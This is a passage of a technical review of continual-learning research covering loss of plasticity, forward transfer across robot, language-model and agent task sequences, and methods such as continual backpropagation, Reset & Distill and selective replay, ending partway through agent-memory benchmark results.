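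The experiments used no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and no learning-rate schedule. Residual networks do far better on CIFAR-10 with both, so the gap may be partly due to the minimal training setup.

### Two thousand tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied much longer sequences in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). *Plasticity* is a network's ability to keep learning from new data, and *loss of plasticity* is the decline of that ability with training. They built tasks from ImageNet by pairing its 1,000 classes, which gives about half a million possible pairs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. Later pairs are no harder than earlier ones on average, so a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

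In the study first released as the preprint *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), convolutional networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they were at best slightly better than a linear classifier, and at some step sizes they were worse. In the preprint, accuracy fell from 89% to 77%. In well-tuned networks, accuracy rose over the sequence and then fell, so forward transfer was probably positive at first and later negative.

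A second experiment addresses the objection about bare-bones training. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time. They used data augmentation, a learning-rate schedule, a penalty on large weights and batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers). The network kept all its old data, so forgetting played no part. At each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes, so the comparison is an example of measure (b). The experienced network was better up to about 40 classes, then fell behind. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's, about as much as a network loses without batch normalisation.

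A simulated ant that learned to walk did much worse. The ant learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm for this. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant did worse after each change. When they kept the friction constant, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. No new task ever arrived, so no earlier task can have taught the ant a wrong lesson. (An agent's data do change as its behaviour changes, even when the world stays the same.)

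### What changes inside the network

In the CIFAR-100 network and the ant's network, many units became *dormant*, meaning they were active less than 1% of the time. The remaining units also became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the *stable rank*, which is low when a layer's units mostly respond to the same things. A layer of 256 units that all respond alike is no more useful than a single unit. In the ant's network, the weights also grew steadily.

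The remedies target these changes. L2 regularisation penalises the squared size of the weights, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. Shrink and perturb does the same and also adds random noise to the weights. Dohare and colleagues' method, *continual backpropagation*, gives a tiny proportion of the least-used units new random weights at each step, so the network always has some fresh units. On ImageNet it did best of the three. On CIFAR-100 it completely removed the loss of learning ability, while shrink and perturb only reduced it. The commonly used methods Adam, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and normalisation made the loss of learning ability worse.

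Dohare and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting plasticity requires a random component. L2 regularisation has no random component, yet the ImageNet network trained with it kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In the ant experiment, L2 regularisation prevented collapse but made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

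Later work has looked for a shared cause of these symptoms. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that networks stop learning new tasks after the curvature of the loss has collapsed. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move, and it can differ in every direction. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½ × h × (distance to the best value)², where h is the curvature. With a step size of 0.01, 500 steps of gradient descent remove more than 99% of the distance if h = 1, but only about 0.5% if h = 0.001. A network that starts a new task with almost no curvature in most directions can therefore barely move in them, however much data it gets.

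The size of the problem also depends on how abruptly the tasks change. Most experiments switch from one task to the next all at once. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. Even when the real change is abrupt, adding intermediate stages that blend the two tasks or sample from both can reduce the loss of plasticity.

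Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet experiment measured accuracy on each task as it arrived. Language models need a different test because their tasks are rarely equally hard, so lower accuracy could mean either that the model is less plastic or that the task is harder. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines plasticity as the ability of a model that has trained for a long time to improve on a new target distribution within a fixed training budget.

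### Robot arms and a matrix of task pairs

Varying the order of the tasks makes it easier to detect when an earlier task has taught a network something that hurts its learning of a later one. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a robot arm on one of their ten tasks, then on a second, for all 100 ordered pairs, including each task followed by itself. They scored the second task by the area measure (c). The average score across all pairs was 0.28, and the lowest was −0.28, for pushing an object after unplugging a peg.

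The researchers expected mostly positive entries because the tasks are related. All of them use the same arm, which observes 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the objects, and acts through four numbers. Many tasks also share steps such as reaching and grasping.

The transfer score depended more on the second task than on the first. Averaged over all first tasks, it ranged from −0.05 when the second task was pushing an object to 0.59 when it was pushing one back. Averaged over all second tasks, it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.39, depending on the first task. Much of the benefit was therefore probably general, such as having weights that already produce sensible movements, and less of it was specific to the first task.

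An arm that practises a task it has just learned should succeed almost from the start, which would score close to 1. The actual average was only 0.38. Wołczyk and colleagues looked for the reason in what the learner does when the task changes. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains one network to choose actions, the *actor*, and another to estimate how much reward will follow, the *critic*. Both learn from a store of recent experience, the *replay buffer*. At each change of task, the learner got a new output layer, emptied its buffer, and began to refill it by acting at random. Wołczyk and colleagues removed these steps in turn:

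| Task followed by itself | Standard procedure | Old output layer kept | Output layer and buffer kept | Output layer kept, no random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Pushing an object | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Unplugging a peg | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Placing on a shelf | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The new output layer made no difference on average, but the training data did. An arm that could already push objects had to train on a buffer full of aimless movements, and its skill deteriorated. Some of what looks like poor transfer in reinforcement learning therefore comes from how the learner restarts rather than from a wrong lesson or damaged weights. Even with these fixes, the scores stayed well below 1.

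Transfer was worse in longer sequences. When the arm learned all ten tasks and then repeated them without any protection against forgetting, its average transfer fell from 0.32 on the first pass to 0.08 on the second. Transfer fell from +0.13 to −0.30 on hammering and from −0.11 to −0.79 on pushing an object, so an arm that had already practised these two tasks learned them more slowly than a fresh one. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, the effect that Ash and Adams found and poor exploration.

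The tasks the arm learned in between also mattered. In eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, chosen because A helps with C more than B does, transfer to C averaged 0.57 straight after A, 0.06 straight after B, and 0.40 after A and then B. PackNet, which freezes a share of the weights after each task and so forgets nothing, reached only 0.19 on the same sequences.

The actor and the critic may need different treatment. When Wołczyk and colleagues protected the critic's old weights as well as the actor's, performance fell sharply, so they let the critic adapt freely. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later method that protects outputs instead of weights. After each task, it stores what both networks output in a sample of situations and penalises later departures from these outputs. The penalty has a separate strength for each network, so an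 experimenter can constrain one while letting the other adapt.

### A task that spoils the next one

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) found a case where the damage seems to depend on the preceding task. They trained a robot arm to sweep an object into a hole, then to push an object past a wall, then to close a window, with 3 million steps for each. An arm trained from scratch learns the second and third tasks well with either SAC or PPO. After the sweeping task, both algorithms failed completely at pushing past the wall, but they then did much better at closing the window.

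If sweeping had ruined the network's general ability to learn, the network should have learned the third task poorly too. However, closing a window may simply be easier, so a damaged network might still manage it. The usual indicators of lost plasticity were mixed. During the second task, many units were dormant and the features had a low rank, which suggests that the network had lost plasticity. But the weights were still changing a lot and the loss function still had plenty of curvature, which suggests that it hadn't.

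Ahn and colleagues then tried four remedies, each of which targets one indicator:

- ReDo resets dormant units.
- InFeR keeps the rank of the features from falling.
- CReLU replaces the activation function with one that keeps gradients from vanishing.
- Wasserstein regularisation keeps the distribution of the weights close to that of a fresh network.

None of these remedies made the arm anywhere near as successful at pushing past the wall as one trained from scratch. Ahn and colleagues argue that such remedies can't fix harm caused by a mismatch between tasks.

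A set of 780 experiments tested how often learning one task harms learning the next, using pairs drawn from 24 tasks that a robot arm can learn from scratch. PPO generally suffered more than SAC. With SAC, tasks that involve plates neither caused nor suffered much harm. Pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were often learned poorly after others, and sweeping tasks both harmed later tasks and were harmed by earlier ones.

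Their own method gives up on the old weights when a new task arrives, but keeps the old skills in a second network:

1. An actor and a critic start from random weights and learn the new task by trial and error.
2. The trained actor performs the task to produce a set of situations, together with the probability it gives each action.
3. A second actor, which never practises any task itself, learns to reproduce these probabilities. It also trains on a small stored sample from every earlier task, so that it doesn't forget them.
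4. The first actor and the critic return to random weights, and the next task begins.

They tested this on longer sequences, chosen so that earlier tasks did little harm in the "easy" one and a lot in the "hard" one. The table gives measure (b), in terms of success rates.

| Method | Easy, SAC | Easy, PPO | Hard, SAC | Hard, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −0.096 | −0.379 | −0.500 | −0.624 |
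| Copying old behaviour | −0.057 | −0.425 | −0.513 | −0.608 |
| Copying old behaviour, with InFeR | −0.117 | −0.075 | −0.503 | −0.462 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.002 | +0.025 | −0.041 | +0.025 |

The 2022 method, which copies old behaviour, almost eliminated forgetting, so forgetting can't explain its low scores. InFeR helped PPO a great deal on the easy sequence, which suggests that part of the harm there came from the condition of the network. It helped much less on the hard sequence, and hardly at all with SAC.

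Reset & Distill scores close to zero because, like the baseline, it learns each new task from scratch. This prevents earlier tasks from harming learning on the new one, but also from helping it. On the robot-arm pairs where earlier training gave a score of 0.5 or more, resetting would do more harm than good.

Ahn and colleagues investigated the cause using Progress & Compress, an older method in which the network learning the new task also receives features from a second network that stores the old skills. When they gave the learning network fresh weights but kept this connection, it still struggled to push past the wall. It succeeded only when they also cut the connection. Since the learning network's weights were new, the harm must have come from the old features, at least in this one sequence with SAC.

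### The same ten tasks with the opposite result

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) recomputed the matrix of task pairs with the same ten tasks and the same algorithm, SAC, but most of its entries were negative.

| Forward transfer, measure (c) | Wołczyk and colleagues | Malagón and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| From the best single earlier task, on average | 0.46 | −0.06 |
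| Plain training through the sequence | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| PackNet | 0.19 | −0.67 |

In the first study, earlier training improved closing a faucet, pressing a handle and closing a window by an average of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.34, respectively. In the second study, almost any earlier task made performance on these three tasks worse.

Malagón and colleagues used a different implementation of SAC and revised versions of the tasks, in which the agent observes 39 numbers instead of 12. They ran each pair three times, while Wołczyk and colleagues typically used 20 runs. The measure may also exaggerate the difference. It divides by headroom, so faster learning from scratch in the revised tasks would make mild harm look severe. Whatever the reason, how well these tasks transfer depends on more than the tasks themselves.

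In the same study, learners trained this time with PPO gained a lot from earlier training when they moved between modes of an Atari game. Plain sequential training scored 0.73 on ten modes of Space Invaders and 0.64 on the modes of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. Modes of one game differ in details such as how fast bombs fall or how heavy the traffic is, so a policy for one mode is nearly right for the others.

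The method of Malagón and colleagues adds a new module for each task and freezes the old ones. The new module takes the old modules' actions as input, mixes them in proportions that depend on the situation, and adds a correction from a small network. It scored 0.01 on the robot tasks, 0.74 on Space Invaders and 0.80 on Freeway. When the old modules all acted at random, the new module learned to ignore them and did as well as a fresh learner. So old knowledge need not hurt a network with fresh weights, if the network can override it. The old modules in this method pass on actions, while the old network in Progress & Compress passes on its internal features. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the different results.

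### Many tasks at every stage

Varied training might prevent both kinds of harm, since an agent that has seen thousands of tasks is less likely to get stuck on the peculiarities of one. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, using Banyan, a grid world they built for the purpose. The agent has to produce a goal object by moving, combining and transforming other objects in the right order, without being shown the recipe. Seth and colleagues can vary the maps, the objects and the structure of the recipes separately.

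They first trained agents on one collection of tasks and then on a second, with new maps, objects or recipe structures. They measured the drop from the agent's success at the end of the first collection to its success at the start of the second. The more varied the first collection was, the closer the drop came to zero, for all three kinds of variety and for two different algorithms. In a second environment, where the agent steers a point that bumps into objects, the drop shrank from about 0.95 with one set of objects to about 0.5 with 1,000. (This isn't one of the four measures. It has no from-scratch baseline, and an agent that fails at both collections has no drop at all.)

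Over ten collections in a row, more variety within each collection stopped helping. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures per collection, the agent's success at the end of a collection rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each (65,536 combinations), it rose only from 0.77 to 0.81. Each increase in variety beyond 16 lowered success on the tenth collection.

Loss of plasticity doesn't explain this well. The agent with the most variety improved its success on the first collection from 0.77 to 0.93 while it trained on the other nine, so it was still learning. Continual backpropagation, replay, separate output layers, larger networks and a transformer all failed to restore its progress on new collections. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a simulated physics world with less regular tasks. Seth and colleagues think that updates keep refining what all the collections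 share, which hinders learning what is specific to the newest one. They compare this to *primacy bias*, in which an agent's earliest experience shapes it too strongly.

The comparison is plausible, because the agent ended up better at the collection it met first than at the one it had just practised. But most of these results come from only three runs each. The experiments also didn't include a fresh agent trained only on the tenth and last collection, so it is unclear whether the experienced agent learned that collection worse than a fresh agent would have, or only worse than an agent with a less varied past.

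## Pretrained models fine-tuned on one task after another

Almost any earlier task might help a network that starts from random weights. A pre-trained language model has already been trained on billions of sentences, including reviews, exam questions and code. If it is *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on one task and then another, the first task can help with the second only if it adds something that pre-training left out. The baseline is also much harder to beat, because the fair comparison is now with the pre-trained model fine-tuned on the second task alone, rather than with a network trained from scratch.

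Meng and colleagues therefore ask when earlier fine-tuning tasks can help. They propose that three conditions must all hold: the new task must leave room for improvement, the old knowledge must come from a suitable earlier task, and something must carry that knowledge throughout training. They tested the conditions mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters, using eight tasks from the TRACE benchmark, including summarising meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. In most experiments, the model got only 50 labelled examples of the new task.

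### Room for improvement

Let S(N) be the model's accuracy on a task after fine-tuning on N of its examples. Then

headroom at N examples = S(500) − S(N).

On the numerical-reasoning task mentioned earlier, the headroom at 10 examples was 19.1 points, and well-chosen data from earlier tasks recovered 6.6 of them. Replaying all the earlier tasks equally gave less than half of that gain. The gain shrank with more labels but never fell below zero on this task. Across the five classification tasks it was generally smaller, and it turned negative once the headroom was gone, because the old data then only took up training steps.

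Meng and colleagues treat headroom as an upper limit on transfer, since no other data should teach a task better than its own. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, because thousands of examples from a nearly identical task could teach a model more than 500 from the task itself.

Some benchmarks leave almost no room to improve accuracy. On 15 text tasks that researchers often use to compare methods, one team found that ten times as much target data raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. The team also tried fourteen ways of reusing an earlier task's weights on these tasks, each time picking the best source in hindsight. The best method gained 0.5 points, and the average method lost 0.8. In an earlier experiment, the team seemed to get large gains, but about 97% of the effect came from a flaw in how they merged and evaluated the weights.

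Headroom also depends on the size of the model. On TRACE, the gain from the best earlier task fell steadily as the model grew, and reached zero at 7 billion parameters. On NumGLUE, a set of eight kinds of numerical-reasoning problem, more data from the target kind still helped the 7-billion-parameter model, but training first on the best of the other kinds added only 0.3 points, compared with 3.3 for the small model.

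### What survives training

The most common way to reuse earlier learning is to start from the old weights. Meng and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to them, called an *adapter*. Starting the new task from the best earlier task's adapter gave the model an early lead, but further training erased it, as also happens on a bowl-shaped loss.

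They then tried two ways of keeping the earlier task present at every step. One adds a penalty that pulls the adapter towards the earlier one, and the other mixes the earlier task's examples into training. Over five pairs of tasks, the model averaged 44.72% with neither method, 45.26% with a weak penalty and 45.47% with mixed-in examples. They conclude that the earlier task has to stay present throughout training to help, and that mixing in its data is the simplest way to do this.

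But mixing raised accuracy by only 0.75 points in total, and a stronger pull lowered it to 44.10%. So the evidence that a head start fades is better than the evidence that data transfer more benefit than weights do. The fading also fits the fourteen failed attempts to reuse weights.

Lanzillota and colleagues found that rehearsing old tasks could slow down learning of a new one. The slowdown is smaller here because the new task has only 50 examples. The small model takes 500 steps with four examples in each, so it trains on each new example 40 times without replay, and still 20 times if half the batches come from old tasks.

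### Which earlier task to use

To find out how much the choice of source task matters, Meng and colleagues trained the small model on all 56 ordered pairs of the TRACE tasks. For each pair, they mixed the source task's data with 50 examples from the target task and measured the change in test loss compared with training on the 50 examples alone. A minus sign means the source task helped. The table shows four of the eight target tasks.

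| Target task | Best source | Worst source | Harmful sources, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of Chinese texts | Central-bank statements, −0.07 | Simplifying German news, +0.06 | 4 |
| Science questions | Central-bank statements, −0.09 | Simplifying German news, +0.27 | 4 |
| Completing Python code | Science questions, −0.76 | Summarising meetings, −0.34 | 0 |
| Arithmetic, second set | Arithmetic, first set, −0.88 | Simplifying German news, 0.00 | 0 |

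Training on the source task first hurt performance on the target task in only 10 of the 56 pairs, and in all 10 the target was one of three of the classification tasks. Every source task helped with the tasks that require writing longer text or code.

Oddly, science questions were the best preparation for Python, closely followed by Chinese stance detection (−0.70). Part of the gain may come from less memorisation rather than from knowledge. A model that sees the same 50 examples 40 times is likely to memorise them, which raises its loss on new text, and any other data would reduce the repetition. Training on the 50 examples alone for half as many steps would help to separate this effect from knowledge transfer.

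A second matrix, for the eight kinds of NumGLUE problem, records accuracy instead of loss and shows many more cases of negative transfer. Earlier data lowered accuracy in 25 of the 56 pairs, although all the tasks require arithmetic. The changes range from −3.0 to +6.0 points. Eleven of the 25 drops are smaller than one point, which is five questions on a 500-question test, so many of them could be noise. The pair with the largest improvement in the TRACE matrix, a 0.88 reduction in loss, also appears in this one, where it gained 4.1 points of accuracy.

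Measuring a full matrix each time a new task arrives would take far too much training, so the team looked for a quick way to predict it. They defined a *task signature*, the direction in which training on a task first changes the adapter. The adapter's correction is the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is also zero at the start, so the gradient for B gives the whole direction. They averaged this gradient over ten small batches, always at the same starting weights, and compared two tasks by the cosine similarity of their gradients.

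The gradient-based method picked the best source for four of the eight tasks, while guessing would get about one right. Methods that compare the texts picked it for at most two. The gradients also reflect pre-training, so the no-free-lunch theorems need not apply.

They also tested the signature on single steps. After one step on the target task, they took a second step of equal size along another task's gradient and measured the loss on fresh target examples. The loss fell by 0.30 for the best-aligned source, 0.12 for a middling one and 0.02 for the worst. A second step on the target task itself lowered it by 1.08, so the step on the best-aligned source helped only a little over a quarter as much.

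### Selected replay

The resulting method, Transfer-Selective Replay, handles each new task as follows:

1. It computes the new task's signature and its cosine with the signature of every earlier task.
2. It turns the cosines into probabilities by dividing each by 0.1, exponentiating, and scaling the results to add up to 1.
3. At each training step, it draws a batch from the new task half of the time. Otherwise it picks an earlier task according to these probabilities and draws a batch from that task's 100 stored examples.
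4. It adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of an older, frozen copy of the model. For replayed data this is the copy saved at the end of that earlier task, and for new data it is the copy from the most similar task.
5. When the task ends, it stores the signature, 100 examples and a copy of the adapter.

If three earlier tasks have cosines of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the method replays them with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. If the cosines are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, the probabilities are 37%, 33% and 30%, so the method replays all three almost equally, which is useful when the tasks are very alike. For the small model on NumGLUE, pooling all the sources did slightly better than picking one, at 34.8% against 34.2%.

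Step 4 is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. It seems to keep the model from drifting. On the 15 text tasks, distillation from a carefully chosen old copy raised final average accuracy from 58.4% to 72.4%, and a randomly chosen copy worked almost as well (71.5%). Accuracy dropped to 51.6% when the researchers removed what the old copies had in common with the pre-trained model and distilled only what was specific to each task.

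They then ran the method on full sequences of eight tasks with 50 examples each. The table compares it with plain sequential training and with replay that draws equally on all earlier tasks.

| Sequence and model size | Plain: just after learning | Equal replay | Selected replay | Plain: end of sequence | Equal replay | Selected replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 0.5 billion | 39.8% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 26.4% | 45.1% | 47.5% |
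| TRACE, 7 billion | 66.0% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 58.4% | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| NumGLUE, 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 31.4% | 33.0% | 28.4% | 33.6% | 35.3% |
| NumGLUE, 7 billion | 58.7% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 55.5% | 57.8% | 58.8% |

Selected replay has the highest accuracy at the end of every sequence, but most of its lead over plain training comes from forgetting less. Forward transfer should appear in the scores just after learning each task, where selection beats equal replay by 0.3 to 1.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. These sequences also have no comparison with a model fine-tuned on each task alone, so the table can't show how much of the 43.9%, for example, comes from earlier tasks.

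GainLoRA, a rival method, gives every task its own adapter and learns how to combine them. On TRACE with the small model, it forgot little, but its accuracy on newly learned tasks was 39.8%, no better than plain training. This result is consistent with the claim that reusing weights seldom helps in such sequences, although Meng and colleagues had to adapt GainLoRA to their own settings.

The method needs stored examples of old tasks, which privacy rules may forbid. Its advantage also depends on some earlier tasks helping more than others. On six pairs of tasks from a large collection of written instructions, earlier data helped in five, but related and unrelated sources helped nearly equally. All the evidence comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters, mostly with 50 labels per task. On TRACE, the gain from the best source disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

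### Learning Python before JavaScript

Transfer can be much larger when the earlier training uses a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of a few hundred examples. In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) continued pre-training language models on prose, Python, mathematics, biomedical text, Chinese and JavaScript in turn. The models had an added component meant to protect old skills, but Ganguli doesn't disclose how it works.

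Ganguli measured *perplexity*, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA 3.1, which went through only the first three stages, had a perplexity of 23.05 on JavaScript after the prose stage and 16.87 after Python, a drop of 26.8% with no JavaScript training in between. A much smaller model trained from random weights went from 37.1 to 14.1, a drop of 62.0%, before it reached the JavaScript stage. Training on JavaScript then lowered it only to 12.1.

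Mathematics gained less, at 2.4% for LLaMA and 16.9% for the smaller model. Ganguli attributes these gains to overlapping structure, which would also explain why mathematics gained less. Python and JavaScript share function calls, loops, nested blocks and variable names made of English words, whereas mathematical prose shares only some notation with code. If this explanation is right, training on Python should not help with a domain that has nothing in common with it.

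The model trained from scratch gained more on both domains, which fits the idea that transfer requires room for improvement. Part of LLaMA's gain may also come from the Python stage restoring some of what it already knew about code. LLaMA had seen a lot of code in its original pre-training, and Ganguli notes that the prose stage shifts even pre-trained models towards prose.

These results are consistent with the finding that inherited weights lose their advantage during training. Ganguli tested the model on JavaScript before training it on that language, so the training could not yet have erased the gain from Python. This is the zero-shot measure (a), with the model after its first stage as the baseline.

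The protective component also limits how well the model learns any new domain. With it, training lowered the smaller model's perplexity on Python from 18.1 to 10.8, while ordinary training lowered a comparable model's from 18.44 to 2.80. JavaScript training might have helped a model without this limit much more.

### Prompts from dissimilar tasks

Another way to fine-tune a language model is to freeze its weights and learn a *soft prompt*, a short series of vectors placed before every input. In Progressive Prompts, each new task gets its own prompt, and the model also receives the prompts of all earlier tasks. Training on the new task never changes the earlier prompts, so what they learned is fully preserved, but it can keep harming performance on later tasks as well as helping it.

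*GRID* (Tiwari, Pal and colleagues, 2025) compares Progressive Prompts with its own method, which merges the less useful old prompts into one. It tests both on six sequences of 15 ordinary text tasks and on three sequences of nine tasks chosen to interfere with one another. The table gives forward transfer averaged over six versions of the language model T5.

| Method | Ordinary sequences | Dissimilar sequences |
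|---|---|---|
| Progressive Prompts | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| GRID | −2.2 | −4.6 |

Transfer was negative throughout. The dissimilar tasks made no difference to Progressive Prompts but removed GRID's advantage. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that merging prompts occasionally discards useful ones when tasks have little in common.

Task order also had large effects. Two of the dissimilar sequences contain the same tasks in opposite orders. With Progressive Prompts on Flan-T5-base, transfer was −1.29 in one order and −12.68 in the other. On the closely related T5-base, it was −7.44 and −1.35 respectively, so the better order changed with the model. Task dissimilarity alone can't explain this.

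The 15 ordinary tasks come from the suite on which Meng and colleagues found almost no headroom. That result may not carry over, because they used a different model and a different kind of fine-tuning. But if T5 also has little to gain on these tasks, earlier tasks can hardly help it and can still hurt it, so an average below zero would be unsurprising.

### Robots that practise too few tasks

In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect of the choice of earlier tasks. They started from a pre-trained robot policy that had been fine-tuned on all 130 tasks of a simulated benchmark. The policy turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They left it unchanged and used trial and error to train a small second network, the *editor*, to correct its movements. They trained the editor on 2, 16 or 112 source tasks, then tested it on 18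 others that were new to the editor but not to the policy.

The editor had three versions. One replaced the whole movement, with a penalty for straying from the policy's proposal. Another added a correction, with the same penalty. The third added a correction with a fixed limit on its size instead of a penalty. On the 18 held-out tasks, the policy alone succeeded about 23% of the time.

| Source tasks | Whole movement, penalty | Correction, penalty | Correction, fixed limit |
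|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4% | 19.7% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 40.3% | 45.1% | 23.1% |
| 112 | 57.6% | 53.7% | 50.0% |

All three editors trained on two tasks raised success on those tasks from 18% to between 87% and 93.5%, but made the robot worse at everything else. Success on the source tasks did not predict transfer.

The researchers also compared individual attempts from the same starting positions. With two source tasks, the whole-movement editor rescued 4.1% of attempts that the policy would have failed and spoiled 21.6% that it would have completed. With 112 source tasks, it rescued 40.4% and spoiled 6.2%. Rerunning the unedited policy spoiled about 2% by chance, so the editor still did some harm with 112 source tasks, but much less than with two.

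Here too, the gain depended on how much room the policy had to improve. On nine tasks that the policy almost never solved, the 112-task editors added 31 to 42 points and spoiled at most 2% of attempts. On five tasks that it solved at least half the time, the two editors with a penalty still added 15 to 18 points, but the one with a fixed limit lost 2 points.

Some of the harm came from corrections that were too large. Halving them after training raised success for every 112-task editor, including from 49% to 58% for the one with a fixed limit. That editor had mostly learned one general adjustment. When Huang and colleagues replaced its corrections with their average over the source tasks, it lost only about 3 points, which could be chance. The other two lost 12 and 18 points, so their corrections depended on what the robot was seeing.

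Having learned many tasks gave the editors little lasting advantage on a new one. The team trained each 112-task editor on a new task and compared it with a fresh editor. Over the full training run, the two editors with a penalty did about as well as fresh ones. The editor with a fixed limit was ahead early on, with 95% success against 86% after 10,000 updates, but the fresh editor caught up. Without replay, the extra training also reduced the success of the editors with a penalty on the old tasks from nearly 90% to less than 25%.

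A second experiment used a different policy and a two-armed robot. An editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 75% to 84% but lowered it on twelve others from 71% to 25%. Training on only a few tasks therefore hurt performance on other tasks in both simulators, though only the first experiment tested whether more source tasks fix this. The two-task results come from one training run per editor, and none of the experiments used a physical robot.

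### Too much pre-training

Pre-training is itself an earlier task, and too much of it can make later fine-tuning less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion.

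They trace the drop in performance to the weights becoming more sensitive. As pre-training goes on, the same small change to the weights, whether from fine-tuning or something else, disturbs more of what the model already knows. A model's score before fine-tuning can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do afterwards. Prakash, He and colleagues found nearly the reverse in networks that had stopped learning, where the loss surface had become so flat that training could barely move the weights.

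## Agents that carry notes and memory from task to task

A language model can also benefit from earlier tasks without any change to its weights, as long as its input on a new task includes text from the old ones. Many *agents*, which are language models that work through tools such as a command line or a search engine, learn only in this way. Updating a large model after every task is expensive and can damage its other abilities, so developers freeze the weights and store the experience outside the model. It can reach later tasks in several forms:

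- In *plain context*, the full record of earlier tasks stays in the model's input until it reaches the length limit.
- With *notes*, the agent writes down what it wants to keep and gets the notes back with the next task.
- With *retrieved memory*, a separate program stores records of past tasks and adds the few that best match the new task to the input. A record can be a raw transcript, a short lesson or a *skill*, which is a written procedure.

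This text stays in the input throughout the new task, so it meets Meng and colleagues' condition that something must carry the old knowledge for the whole task. Like the old prompts in Progressive Prompts, it can also keep hurting performance on that task.

The natural baseline is the same agent with its memory reset before every task, as described in the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026).

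### Six sequences with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with reset runs of the same agents on six sequences of 12 to 120 tasks. The agents fixed bugs in two Python projects, worked out which radio channels were occupied, estimated patients' survival from a series of clinical studies, answered questions about a database, played poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecast furniture sales. The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure that a model can't know from pre-training, such as how a poker opponent reacts to large bets. Two or three experts checked that each sequence was realistic and that experience should help.

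The *gain* on a task is the agent's reward with experience minus its reward after a reset. To compare the six sequences, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by headroom:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward after resets) / (highest possible reward − average reward after resets).

This is measure (c) with reward in place of the area under the learning curve.

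In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so it earns 0.93 after one query and 0.80 after three. A wrong answer scores 0. The column names are hard to interpret (vrf marks a verified purchase), and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers such facts needs fewer queries for later questions.

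After question 20, the database changes. Among other things, a new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old price column remains. A query that used to be right still returns a number, but that number is now out of date.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained the most on this sequence. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it had an average reward of 0.551 with experience and 0.205 after resets, a normalised gain of 44% (0.346/0.795). Over all six sequences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context did best, at 25.4%.

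Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. They tested most of those systems with one model, GPT-5.4, which allows a direct comparison:

| System, all with GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Plain context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Codex, a coding agent that condenses long histories | 14.6% (few runs) | $27 |
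| ACE, which keeps a playbook and updates it after each task | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

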